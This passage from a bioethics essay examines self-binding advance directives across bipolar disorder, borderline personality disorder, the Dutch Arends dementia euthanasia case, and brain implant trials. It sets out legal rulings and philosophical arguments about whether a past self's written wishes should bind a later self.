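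Very few Dutch patients have made a directive. Many professionals know little about them, and one patient was shocked to learn how long the option had existed without anyone mentioning it. Drafting a directive takes time, and some psychiatrists doubt that it is worth the effort. Patients may not want to plan for another breakdown, or may not understand their illness well enough to do so. Clinicians can also record a patient's preferences on a "care card", which is simpler but not binding. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment should begin at once, but the authorisation did not arrive within three days. Such a delay gives professionals little reason to recommend directives to other patients. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* argues that rules intended to increase patients' autonomy under the 2020 act have also given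 them more bureaucracy.

Interviewees hardly mentioned the objections that philosophers and lawyers raise, such as the difficulty of allowing for a change of mind. Van Melle and colleagues suggest that these concerns may not apply in practice. But they recruited patients through professionals who worked with directives, and they acknowledge that this sample was likely to be favourable. Patients who had refused to sign because they feared they couldn't change their minds later would not have been in the study.

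### Acting while the person may still have capacity

On the fourth day of a new episode, the teacher has stopped taking her lithium and is sleeping three hours a night. When her doctor visits, she correctly explains what lithium does, says it makes her hands shake, and puts her poor sleep down to having exams to mark. She may well have the capacity to refuse admission. If the doctor waits until she loses that capacity, the directive will come too late to protect her savings, but acting now may mean that the hospital detains a capable adult because of an instruction she no longer accepts.

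Gergel and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle to a workable directive. Some writers would let doctors enforce a directive whether or not the patient has capacity. Others would base enforcement on risk, or treat capacity as a matter of degree. Most survey respondents seemed to want something simpler. They assumed doctors would act only after the patient had lost capacity, and they described that loss as a clear shift. Only twelve of the 565 respondents worried about how doctors would establish it.

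Gergel and colleagues take this as reassurance, but the respondents were mostly describing severe illness, and the hard decisions come in the first few days. A Dutch patient whose directive permitted some excitement struggled to say when excitement became hypomania, the milder state that can precede mania. Another patient's sister warned the clinical team that something was wrong. The team replied that they had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing, but within a few weeks the sister turned out to be right.

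Relatives may spot the signs earlier than professionals, but they also have interests of their own. In Potthoff and colleagues' study of 22 patients, relatives, professionals and researchers in Germany, one professional imagined a relative producing the directive during a family quarrel and announcing that the time had come to use it. One patient wanted several doctors to agree that the person had lost capacity before anyone used the directive.

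Dutch law does not fully settle what the teacher's doctor should do. Under the 2020 act, clinicians must honour a patient's wishes about compulsory care unless the patient lacks capacity, their life is in acute danger or they pose a serious risk to others. But the directive and the refusal both express the teacher's wishes. The draft bill's explanatory notes, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting*, add that capacity fluctuates and that a doctor's test of it applies only to the moment of testing.

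The doctor can at least make the test more specific. Capacity concerns a particular decision, here whether to stop lithium after three episodes that began the same way. The doctor might ask the teacher what happened those times and why she expects this time to be different. If the teacher cannot take the question seriously, that is some evidence that she is unable to weigh the decision. But the doctor must be willing to accept a good answer, because the teacher can never pass if any disagreement with the directive counts as a sign of incapacity.

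She could also write the directive so that early signs lead only to mild measures. Patients and relatives in the German study generally saw early admission as help, but were more critical of early compulsory medication. The teacher might let her sister hold her bank card after three bad nights, ask for admission if she gets worse, and allow compulsory medication only after two psychiatrists agree that she has lost capacity. She would give up some of the benefit of early treatment, but a false alarm would mean a few days without a bank card instead of weeks in hospital.

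### The objection from borderline personality disorder

Some patients ask for compulsory admission although they will probably have capacity throughout. Borderline personality disorder involves rapid changes of emotion and, often, impulsive self-harm. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) reports that in Stockholm some patients with the disorder come to an emergency unit, say that they cannot trust themselves to resist suicidal impulses, and will accept admission only if it is compulsory. Swedish law does not provide for this, but most of the psychiatrists in Lundahl and colleagues' earlier studies had come across it.

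Lundahl and colleagues argue that doctors should detain people only if they lack capacity and will benefit from detention, and that it is doubtful these patients meet either condition. The patients can usually reason about their treatment even in a crisis. Compulsory care may leave them less able to cope with the next crisis and teach them that threatening suicide is the way to get help.

Lundahl and colleagues argue that even if the patient chose the compulsion herself, staff would still have to restrain or medicate a capable person who had since changed her mind. They also object to the argument that the earlier request expresses what she really wants, because nobody can reliably tell which of two conflicting desires is authentic, and a destructive wish is not inauthentic merely because it is destructive. Finally, they reject the claim that brain abnormalities deprive these patients of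 free will. If brain processes had that effect, they would have it in everyone, and doctors could use the same argument to detain healthy people.

Emergency doctors have a more practical reason to agree to the request, because a patient they send home may die that night. Lundahl and colleagues reply that detention is not safe either, and cite research linking the use of crisis services to later suicide risk. This evidence is limited because the people who use crisis services most may already be the most at risk. Lundahl and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows whether a single night's detention has the same harmful effects as a longer stay.

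Under their standard, a self-binding contract also adds little, because doctors may already give compulsory care without earlier consent if a patient lacks capacity and will benefit. A defender of directives can answer that doctors can still learn from the earlier instructions which treatment she would choose and which signs to take seriously. But this answer applies only to patients who lose capacity. A patient who keeps it may have changed her mind for reasons doctors should consider, and the case for holding her to an earlier request is much weaker. Lundahl and colleagues accept that such contracts may be suitable for mania, because it can take away capacity.

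### How other countries treat psychiatric directives

Most psychiatric directives outside the Netherlands state what a patient wants or refuses, and do not bind the patient to accept treatment. In *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*, Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno (2025) compare three countries that give such directives very different force.

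| Country | Advance refusal of psychiatric treatment | Advance consent to compulsory treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Binds doctors, even after involuntary admission | No specific law |
| Switzerland | After involuntary admission, doctors need only take it into account | Patients can give it, but it is not binding |
| Netherlands | Doctors can override it if the patient meets the criteria for compulsory care | Enforceable once a judge authorises the treatment |

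German law thus lets a patient require doctors to leave her mania untreated, whereas Dutch law lets her arrange for treatment over her own objection. German patients can also withdraw a directive without formalities. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense because the person withdrawing it is usually returning to care and giving up a dangerous refusal. Under the German approach, however, a hospital may have to hold someone who is a danger to others without being allowed to give the treatment that would let them leave.

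In the United States, such directives are mostly advisory, and doctors can override them in an emergency. The UN committee on disability rights wants countries to abolish involuntary treatment, but it also supports everyone's right to plan ahead. These positions conflict over self-binding directives, in which patients plan ahead for their own involuntary treatment. Swiss practice may soon change, since the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences was revising its guidelines on coercion in 2025.

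### The recovered person's verdict

Elster and Schelling both gave reasons to distrust later approval. The teacher's approval is better evidence than most because the treatment, unlike some upbringings, does not create the person who later approves of it. She recovered from three episodes in which nobody acted early, and each time she wanted much the same things as before. She would be there to judge the fourth episode whether or not her doctors had followed the directive, and she can compare it with the other three.

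Her verdict can still be mistaken. If the hospital admits her on the fourth day and no mania follows, she can't know whether the doctors prevented an episode or detained her when she was only tired. She could count how many of her other sleepless weeks ended in mania. If only half did, her trigger is probably too sensitive. She may also find it easier to agree with psychiatrists she will depend on again, and she has some reason to defend a directive she signed, so her regret would be more informative than her thanks.

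Gergel and colleagues cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later considered their involuntary treatment justified. Others did not, and a recurrent illness gives them a chance to act on their disagreement. This makes such illnesses the most favourable case for binding a later self. A person with advancing dementia will not recover to review an earlier directive, and the young Russian never got to review the document he had signed. One of the Dutch patients revised her directive after each episode, adding which drugs had suited her and which had not. If the teacher decides that her doctors acted too soon, she can change three sleepless nights to five before she falls ill again, or withdraw the directive.

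## The Dutch dementia case: a written request its author no longer understood

Unlike the teacher with bipolar disorder, a person with Alzheimer's disease can correct her directive only while she still understands it. After that, other people decide what she meant. On 22 April 2016, Marinou Arends, a nursing-home doctor in The Hague, ended the life of a seventy-four-year-old woman with severe dementia. She had asked for this in writing, but by 2016 she no longer knew what the word "euthanasia" meant. Arends became the first doctor to face a criminal court under the Dutch Euthanasia Act of 2002. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, call the patient Mrs Cornel, an invented name.

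Ending someone's life at their request is a crime in the Netherlands, but the Act exempts doctors who meet six conditions. The two most important are that the patient's request is voluntary and well considered, and that she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. If a patient who can no longer express her will made a written request while she had capacity, the doctor may act on it. The other conditions then apply *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes). No doctor ever has to comply with the request.

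Doctors rarely use that permission. Between 2012 and 2019 they reported 947 cases of euthanasia involving dementia, and only 14 of these relied on a written directive (Buijsen, 2022, *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*).

### The two versions of the directive

Mrs Cornel's mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When Mrs Cornel was diagnosed with the disease in 2012, she wrote a directive with a personal clause about dementia. She updated the clause in January 2015, when her general practitioner (GP) believed she still had capacity. She kept most of the text, including her refusal to enter an institution for people with dementia, but changed two sentences.

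| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| When she wants euthanasia | While she still has some capacity but can no longer live at home with her husband | "when I deem the time is right" |
| Closing sentence | She trusts that she will receive voluntary euthanasia once her life has reached the state described | She trusts that, once her quality of life is poor enough, it will happen "at my request" |

The 2012 version had a trigger that other people could check, since they would know when she had to leave home. But she also assumed that she would still have some capacity then, and she did not. In the 2015 version, she replaced both conditions with her own judgment. She may have intended to ask for euthanasia herself, in which case she was only giving notice of a request that she never made. Or she may have wanted doctors to act if she had to enter a nursing home, and hoped to choose an earlier day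 herself while she could.

Other evidence supports the second reading. She gave her husband and daughter authority to press for the directive if she could not. In a standard clause on the form, she accepted the risk that a doctor might act on her request even though she would have changed her mind if fully conscious. Her geriatrician had told her that the Royal Dutch Medical Association required patients to confirm their wish shortly before euthanasia. Arends suggests in a book about the case that this is why the wording changed. The explanation is plausible, but Arends has the most to gain from it.

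### What she said later

Towards the end of 2015, Mrs Cornel often told her family that she wanted to die and then added, "But not now." Her GP explained what euthanasia was, and she said she did not want it. When the GP reminded her about nursing homes, she said that in that case she might want it. When the GP described how it worked, she thought it was going too far. The GP later told a Regional Euthanasia Review Committee, one of the panels that check every reported case, that Mrs Cornel had lost capacity for this decision at some point in her last year, but could not say exactly when.

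She entered the nursing home in March 2016. She had worked with young children all her life, and she mistook the other residents for pupils, gave them tasks, and became distressed when they disobeyed. At night she wandered the corridors, banging on doors in search of her husband. Wijsbek and Nys report that she told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die, but never said yes on the three occasions when Arends asked her whether to help her die. Sometimes she answered that things were not that bad yet.

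Arends observed Mrs Cornel for a month and consulted her family, the treatment team and two independent doctors, who all supported going ahead. On the last morning Arends put a sedative in Mrs Cornel's coffee without telling her, and later injected a second dose. As Arends administered the drug that induces a coma, Mrs Cornel sat up. Her family held her while Arends gave her the rest. Arends first described the movement as physical resistance and later as a reflex, and an anaesthetist agreed with the later description.

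### How five bodies read the same document

The review committee accepted that Mrs Cornel had suffered unbearably. But it found that her 2015 clause could be read in two incompatible ways, and held that Arends should have followed the more restrictive reading because death is irreversible. On that reading, she had made no valid request. The committee also objected to the secret sedation and to Arends's failure to stop when Mrs Cornel sat up. It reasoned that someone who can't understand euthanasia may still be able to decide that she does not want a needle in her arm.

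The regional medical disciplinary board reprimanded Arends in 2018, and the central board reduced this to a warning in 2019. Both found the directive too ambiguous to act on. Arends had told the regional board that she would have gone ahead even if Mrs Cornel had said no, because a person with such severe dementia could no longer mean it. The board replied that patients with dementia can still refuse euthanasia. According to *First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019), the board also held that a consistent wish to die at the time could have made up for the unclear text, even though Mrs Cornel lacked capacity.

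In September 2019, the district court in The Hague cleared Arends. It held that Mrs Cornel's directive would have had no purpose if she had wanted euthanasia only when she could choose the moment herself. That goes too far, because a document announcing a later request can still help a doctor recognise that request when it comes. Her repeated conversations with her GP, her geriatrician and her family were better evidence, and they persuaded the court that the moment she had in mind was admission to a nursing home. The court also ruled that Arends had no duty to ask for confirmation from someone who could not understand the question.

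The Public Prosecution Service (2019) disagreed with the judgment but recognised how heavily the case weighed on Arends, and it did not appeal. Instead, the procurator general, an independent legal officer at the Supreme Court, asked the court to clarify the law. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that such a ruling has no legal consequences for the people involved.

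On 21 April 2020, the Supreme Court upheld the district court's judgment and set aside the disciplinary board's view that the directive could not be interpreted. According to its summary, Dutch Supreme Court (2020), doctors should look beyond the wording to other circumstances that show what the patient intended. But the directive must contain a request for euthanasia in the situation where dementia has left the patient unable to express her will. If she has no serious physical illness, it must also show that she considered the dementia itself unbearable. She must actually be suffering unbearably, and the doctor should normally consult two independent colleagues instead of one. Her behaviour can still rule out euthanasia if it shows that she is not in the condition she described.

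Buijsen regards the ruling as poorly argued. The Act applies when a patient can no longer express her will, which, read literally, describes someone in a deep coma, not someone who answers "not now". The Supreme Court relied on what members of parliament had said twenty years earlier and did not discuss the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to protect people who can't decide freely about their own deaths. The court might have reached the same result if it had discussed the Convention, but readers can't tell how. The ruling also left the committee's original judgment in place, because the Supreme Court has no power to overturn it.

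The guidance for doctors nevertheless changed. Under the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*, an insert to their code of practice, if a patient objects while she can still express her will, doctors may treat this as withdrawing the directive, and euthanasia cannot go ahead. Once she can no longer express her will, her objections cannot withdraw the directive, but they are still evidence about her present condition and whether she is suffering. The medical association also dropped its advice against euthanasia for patients who can no longer communicate, DutchNews.nl reported. Prosecutors and the committees were still arguing in 2021 over how far doctors could go and who had the final say, according to DutchNews.nl's *Public prosecutor questions new euthanasia code for doctors*. The committees have since issued new editions of the code, most recently on 1 January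 2026.

### Whose interests should decide

The courts gave a great deal of authority to a written request that its author no longer understood. Dworkin defended this kind of authority in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished *experiential interests*, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from *critical interests*, which concern whether a person's life goes well by her own standards. A father who wants his children to thrive has a critical interest in their success, even if he never hears about it.

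Dworkin also asked why we let people make choices that harm them, such as smoking. He answered that autonomy protects people's ability to live by their own character and convictions. In his argument for precedent autonomy, someone with advanced dementia can no longer make new choices of this kind, so we respect her autonomy by following the ones she made before.

Dworkin's hardest example is Margo, a real Alzheimer's patient described by a medical student named Firlik. Margo didn't remember her carers' names and listened to the same songs repeatedly, but Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. Dworkin imagined that she had earlier signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia. He concluded that doctors should follow it, because her critical interests outrank the pleasure she takes in her days. Wijsbek and Nys point out that Mrs Cornel's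 directive and her suffering favoured the same decision, so her case did not require such a choice.

Unlike Dworkin, Wijsbek and Nys also distinguish treating Margo against her directive, which would violate her autonomy, from declining to kill her, which would not, because nobody has a right to be killed. Asscher and van de Vathorst go further than Dutch law and argue that, morally, doctors should follow a euthanasia directive even if the patient shows no sign of suffering. They reason that anyone who signs one should already have considered that she might end up content.

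The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objects that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future. Margo's carers can no longer help the woman she used to be, so they should do what is best for her as she is now. In reply, Dworkin's defenders point to a sailor who loved his wooden boat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, it makes sense to look after the boat for his sake even when he is dead. The example shows that past interests can still matter, but not how much, because maintaining the boat does the sailor no harm, while following Margo's directive could end a life she enjoys.

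Agnieszka Jaworska questions whether patients like Margo have lost as much as Dworkin assumes. On Dworkin's account, autonomy requires both holding values and being able to act on them. Alzheimer's often destroys the ability to act on values before the ability to hold them, because a person who forgets what happened five minutes ago can't carry out a plan. Jaworska describes a patient who could not name the day of the week or find the bathroom, but who volunteered for research because she thought she should "help her fellow man". Jaworska argues that such a person's present values should guide her care, and that those around her should help her act on them.

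Seana Shiffrin requires even less and would protect any patient who can make choices and control some of her experiences. *Advance decisions in dementia* similarly defends a right to autonomy in the present, based on the "sense of liberty" it gives, and adds that Dworkin's own theory does not require following earlier decisions. The bioethicist Karin Jongsma is more sceptical because she thinks that people with dementia mostly have passing wishes, and that values require reflection over time.

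Mrs Cornel might have met Jaworska's standard. She still looked for her husband every night, and after fifty years of marriage, her wish to be with him is hard to regard as a passing one. Taking it seriously would have meant asking how she could be with him. But he could no longer care for her at home and could not move into the nursing home, so even a doctor who put her present values first could not have given her what she most wanted.

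### Whether she was still the same woman

If survival depends on psychological connections, as Parfit argued, Mrs Cornel's directive might have belonged to somebody else, because very few memories linked the woman in the nursing home to the one who signed it. Bioethicists call this the *someone-else problem*.

Wijsbek and Nys answer that human beings are biological organisms that become persons some time after birth and may stop being persons before death. In their view, the woman in the nursing home was no longer the same person, but she was still the same individual, and Mrs Cornel had worried about this individual's future. Denying that she was the same individual oddly implies that Mrs Cornel ceased to exist before she died and that a new human being appeared in her bed.

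The philosopher Jeff McMahan shows that this answer does not settle the matter. He accepts that the same individual survives dementia but argues that she has less reason to care about her earlier or later self as the psychological connections between them weaken. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defend the directive even if a new individual has replaced the old one. They hold that if the successor is not a person, the earlier person has something like a property right over it, much as people decide what happens to their corpses. But a woman with severe dementia can feel, unlike a corpse, so Buchanan and Brock need a further argument for extending the right to a conscious being.

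A separate objection is that, even though she is the same woman, she could not have known what she was deciding about. L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if a person can't know what it will be like until she has it, and having it changes how she evaluates it. Her standard example is having a child. Emily Walsh applies the idea to dementia, arguing that people who would now hate to spend their days watching children's television may enjoy it once they have dementia.

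Mrs Cornel had watched three members of her family decline, so she had better evidence than most people. She expected to suffer in a nursing home, and she did. Others who dread the same future may turn out like Margo, so Mrs Cornel's case doesn't show that people usually predict well. Wijsbek and Nys also note that some people object to the condition itself, however it feels. Govert den Hartogh writes that the prospect of being happy with the Teletubbies would make dementia more horrible to him, so telling him that he will enjoy the programme doesn't answer his objection.

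### Revoked values and lost values

Den Hartogh, whom Wijsbek and Nys quote at length, disagrees with the suggestion that people with dementia adapt to their condition as new wheelchair users often do. People who start using a wheelchair often find life better than they feared. They reconsider and revise what matters to them, and nobody would hold them to an earlier statement that they would rather be dead. Den Hartogh's example is the biblical Saul, who persecutes Christians until a vision on the road to Damascus makes him one of them, known as Paul. Saul's old values no longer determine what is good for Paul, because Paul has revoked them.

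Den Hartogh says that dementia is not a conversion. If he reaches the state described in his own directive, he will not have revoked the values he expressed there; they will only have "disappeared beyond the horizon". He will no longer be able to judge his life by them, but others can still do so for him. Wijsbek and Nys add that the important point about Paul is that he rejected his old values himself and did not just wake up with different ones.

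This suggests that the archive should yield if the person has rejected its values, but not if she has only lost awareness of them. This rule explains why the older Russian nobleman has a strong case against his wife. He remembers his socialism and rejects it, so he is in Paul's position. The rule also explains why we may follow an unconscious patient's earlier refusal of treatment, since she has not changed her mind.

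As stated, however, the rule protects too many earlier values. R. M. Hare's young classical scholar probably never revoked his boyhood wish to drive trains. It faded as he became interested in other things, yet nobody thinks he is still bound by it. The reason must be that he can reconsider the wish whenever he likes and reject it. Archived values therefore bind someone only if she has not revoked them and can no longer judge for herself.

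The date on which she lost the ability therefore matters a great deal. When Mrs Cornel told her GP in late 2015 that euthanasia was going too far, she might have been withdrawing her request, or she might already have been unable to understand it. Under the committees' 2020 code, her words would have ended the matter if she was withdrawing the request, but would only have been evidence about her condition if she no longer understood it. Her GP could only date the change to within a year.

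Saying "not now" does not revoke a request, but her 2015 clause had left it to her to judge whether the time had come. If she understood the question, she was applying her directive by saying no, but if she did not, she could no longer make the judgment it required. We can't tell from Den Hartogh's distinction which of these happened, or what the clause meant.

Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, tests Jongsma's related argument that, because people with dementia do not choose what they forget, their remaining values should not outrank their earlier ones. Sergeant imagines Carl, who cared for his grandmother until she no longer recognised him. He tells his doctor that he wants no life-extending treatment if he ever reaches that stage. A car crash then erases his memory of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of the instruction, he says that recognising his family no longer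 seems relevant to whether he should go on living. Carl did not choose this change in his values, but his doctor should clearly respect it.

This is a good objection to Jongsma and a weaker one to den Hartogh. Carl heard about his old instruction, understood it and revoked it, even if an injury prompted him to. Sergeant's second version, in which Carl develops Alzheimer's, is harder. He forgets his grandmother and shows no fear of his illness. He enjoys the birds and the newspaper, and says that although things are simpler now, he has learned to enjoy what is left. He has not revoked his directive, because he doesn't know that it exists. But he has gone beyond contentment by comparing his present life with his earlier one and finding it worth having.

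Patients may therefore go through a period in which they can still value things but can no longer formally withdraw a directive. Den Hartogh's rule gives the directive full authority as soon as this period begins. Sergeant would instead have relatives and carers work out what the patient wants now, using the directive only as a guide. Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, whereas the patient's interest in surviving is vital. Dutch law partly protects the second Carl, because he is not suffering unbearably and so no doctor could lawfully give him euthanasia. That safeguard would not apply to a directive refusing antibiotics.

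The distinction also protects earlier values better against forgetting than against corruption. Paul's conversion counts as a revocation whether he saw the truth or was deceived. In the persuaded country, parliament debated the privacy laws and repealed them, so by this rule the old values have lost their authority. They would have kept it only if the advisers had made people forget about privacy without persuading them to reject it.

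The writer of a directive can reduce some of these problems by stating in advance what should happen if she later seems happy or asks for something the directive forbids. American law does not allow euthanasia directives, but some Americans sign instructions to stop spoon-feeding them in advanced dementia. *New VSED Advance Directive* (Pope, Brodoff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form on which people state what carers should do if they later appear to want food. One option is a small amount of feeding for comfort. The paper describes Margot Bentley, a Canadian nurse who had asked for "no nourishment or liquids" if she became incurably ill. She did not mention hand feeding or say what to do if she kept swallowing, and her nursing home fed her for years over her daughters' objections. The paper also describes two women who stopped eating and drinking while they still had capacity. People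 do this partly because they fear that nobody will follow their directives later, and they give up time they would have enjoyed.

### How doctors decided in fourteen cases

In *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, Coers, Ronde and colleagues (2026) examined how people used such directives in practice. They held 29 interviews with doctors, other professionals and relatives about fourteen Dutch patients. Doctors had carried out euthanasia in seven cases and decided against it in the other seven. Of the seven patients who died by euthanasia, only two had clearly lost capacity. Three still had it, and the capacity of the other two was doubtful, so most were in a different position from Mrs Cornel. The interviews took place in 2020, but the researchers had recruited the doctors in spring 2019, and most of the decisions probably came before the court rulings.

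Doctors disagreed about how much a written directive could prove. One saw a directive only as confirmation that a wish had lasted. Another thought a patient's directive was clear enough to count as her request, because she had plainly stated in it that she did not want to be in a nursing home. Several gave more weight to a personal account than to a form downloaded from the internet, and used conversations with relatives to fill gaps.

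Other patients' statements could be as confusing as Mrs Cornel's. One woman asked for "that injection" but could not keep in mind that it would kill her. A man could no longer reflect well enough to pass a capacity test, but spent his days writing "dead" and "gone" on scraps of paper. One doctor considered what to do if a patient told nurses twenty times a day that he wanted to die, then said once that he did not want to after all. The doctor would not simply count the remarks, and would need to hear the wish to die from the patient again.

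Doctors' decisions often depended on whether the patient was visibly suffering. One doctor explained that a patient sitting contentedly on the couch did not meet the legal condition, whatever the directive said. Relatives could see the same patient very differently. One man's spouse was still upset that a doctor had turned down the request by saying "But he still dances". At home the man kept falling, needed a catheter and shouted in anguish at night. In another case, doctors thought the family was suffering more than the patient. He died without euthanasia, and his spouse felt guilty about how long it took.

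The doctors had reason to be careful about relatives' accounts. One admitted she had been drawn into a spouse's point of view until consulting a colleague led her to decide against euthanasia. But a doctor who visits for an hour can also miss what happens at night. Patients' fears of nursing homes were not always justified either. One doctor had known people who dreaded moving in but "blossomed after a few months", which gives Walsh's argument some support.

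The people interviewed considered euthanasia unjustifiable when they could not reconcile the written request, the patient's present expressions and the visible suffering. In practice, they were readier to stop the procedure because of present signs than Dworkin would be, and often readier than the Supreme Court requires. The sample may understate this caution, because it included many doctors with unusual experience of complex euthanasia requests.

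The last moments remained difficult even after everyone had agreed. One team decided beforehand to stop at once if the patient resisted. A case manager on that team slept for about an hour the night before, wondering what would happen if the patient said no. Other doctors defended putting a sedative in a patient's coffee as kinder than holding the patient down, although a sedated patient has little chance to resist.

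## Brain implants that change the person who must decide

A brain implant can change what a person wants while she can still understand, weigh and defend her choices, whereas dementia had left Mrs Cornel unable to understand her directive by the time her doctor acted on it. If doctors ask a patient with an implant whether to keep it, her answer may reflect preferences that the device helped to produce, and an ordinary test of capacity will not reveal this. Unlike dementia, though, some implants can be switched off so that doctors can ask the patient again.

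### The man who chose his mania

Deep brain stimulation, in which a device sends a current through electrodes implanted in the brain, can relieve the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and three colleagues described a 62-year-old patient whose stimulation made him manic three years after his operation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and lost his mental competence, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgment came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. No intermediate setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms.

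A man treated with deep brain stimulation could live without it in a nursing home, bedridden but clear-headed, or with it on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. His doctors considered him competent with the stimulation off, so they let him choose then. He chose to keep the stimulation and entered the ward under a legal committal order, as he had wished. *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) retells the case and confirms his choice.

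The teacher with bipolar disorder would use a hospital stay to end her mania, whereas this man accepted a hospital stay so that his mania could continue. Anyone who assumed that a clear-headed person would choose to stay clear-headed would have been wrong about him. His doctors could ask him about the actual choice after he had lived in both conditions, so they didn't have to guess or interpret an old document. Mrs Cornel's GP couldn't find out in this way what her 2015 clause meant.

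However, he was hardly a neutral judge, because he could not get out of bed and one of the two options would let him walk. He may also have remembered the mania too fondly. With the stimulation off, he was in an abnormal state too, and was not really the man who had agreed to the operation. His disease had advanced since then, so he was more disabled without stimulation than he had been before, and he now knew what mania was like.

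But having a personal stake does not make someone's judgment defective. He was the one who would have to lie in bed, and his misery was a good reason to want to get up. It would have disqualified him only if it had stopped him from weighing what he would lose, and his doctors thought he could still do that. A better reason for caution is that preferences can vary from day to day, like those of Schelling's patient who begged for death at night and was glad to be alive at noon. Doctors could ask several times before acting. They could also turn the stimulation down once or twice a year and ask whether the patient still prefers the ward, though this would mean some days in bed.

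The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that the man may have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated when not. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it is Kraemer's interpretation, not something he said. He may simply have wanted to get out of bed. His doctors could respect his choice without deciding which state was the real him. They relied on his judgment when he was unstimulated because only then could he weigh the decision.

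### Patient R

The best-known dispute over removing an implant concerns a *brain-computer interface*, a device that records brain activity and turns it into some output. This one did not stimulate the brain. The company NeuroVista tested it in fifteen Australians with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Electrodes on the surface of the brain picked up patterns that tend to precede a seizure, and a hand-held unit warned the patient with lights and sounds in time to take medication or get somewhere safe.

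Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the fifteen. Four felt more confident or more in control. One mostly ignored the warnings. Another, Patient 3, had always avoided thinking of herself as epileptic. A unit that was "always beeping and always red" made her feel sick all the time, and she became depressed. Patient 6 found the device alien at first, but after a while "it was me, it became me", and she said she had found herself with it.

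Later papers call her Patient R, and journalists have named her Rita Leggett. Before the operation she could not go to the supermarket alone, Gilbert said in an interview quoted in Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*. She lived happily with the implant for three years. In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money and her neurologist told her the implant would have to come out, according to a New Yorker article excerpted on downes.ca, *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy it (jmason.ie, 2024, quotes Gilbert on the negotiations). The company refused because nobody would be left to support the device. She later said that losing it "was like taking away that part of myself that made me complete".

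*Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) describes the removal of the woman's implant as non-voluntary. That is fair if it means she had no acceptable alternative, but she seems to have agreed to the operation in the end. Gilbert and colleagues also do not mention any earlier promise to give the device back. Her story is therefore good evidence of how attached a person can become to an implant, but it does not directly test whether an advance agreement to removal should be binding.

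### Holding a participant to her agreement

Suppose a woman with epilepsy joins a similar trial and signs a form stating that surgeons will remove the device when the study ends. Three years later, she is competent, the device works, and she refuses to have it removed.

Spillman and Sade (2025), in *Clinical Trials of Xenotransplantation and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, propose a Ulysses contract for trials of brain implants. Before the operation, participants would commit themselves to consent later to the implant's removal, as the trial's design requires. Because an implant may change someone's personality, the contract's authority comes from the person as she was before the device could influence her. Spillman and Sade had earlier recommended similar contracts for people who receive pig organs, who must accept lifelong monitoring in case an animal virus spreads to others.

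Other reasons to enforce the agreement do not depend on distrusting her later judgment. The sponsor admitted her to the trial on the understanding that the device would come out. If she keeps it, the electrodes may shift or become infected, and in ten years there may be no engineer who knows how it works. If every participant could demand lifelong maintenance, a small company might never be able to afford a trial, which would harm future patients.

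These considerations are serious, but they do not justify operating on a competent woman who refuses. The comparison with pig organs gives little support here, because a seizure predictor cannot start an epidemic. If she has broken a promise the sponsor relied on, she may owe it money or have to release it from any duty to maintain the device. Courts usually make people who break contracts pay compensation, and would be very unlikely to order brain surgery. Spillman and Sade accept that the final decision must ordinarily remain with the participant, because surgery without her consent would be battery. They add that the researcher should be allowed to tell her that she can refuse even if she agreed earlier. These concessions reduce their contract to a strong statement of intent.

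Some clinicians and ethicists have argued that researchers need not pay to remove a device if the expense would make the research unsustainable. *The ethics of explantation* objects that this puts a project's finances ahead of participants' basic rights. The objection would be even stronger against a sponsor that wanted to save money by removing a device against a participant's will.

A participant may be allowed to keep an implant but still lose its benefits. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* states that participants may leave a study at any time and that this may include refusing removal. But Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026) report that US courts have so far recognised no freestanding right to an experimental treatment and typically reject claims against sponsors after a trial. A woman in Leggett's position could therefore refuse removal and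 be left with a device that no longer warned her. Ethics committees could raise the problem before a trial begins, but the Dutch committees examined in *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants* seldom discussed removal. In both of the brain-computer interface studies they reviewed, the committees did consider letting participants decide whether to continue using the device.

### The argument against Ulysses contracts in trials

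Hurst and Bobier argued against such contracts in *Neuro-Nonsense* (2025). According to Zhao and Lin's summary in *Consent in flux* (2026), Hurst and Bobier hold that nobody should use a Ulysses contract to override a competent participant who has changed her mind after living with the device. That participant is competent, whereas the teacher's directive is meant for a time when mania has taken away her capacity. Hurst and Bobier's position is also consistent with how medicine treats most advance directives, which give way when a competent patient says something else.

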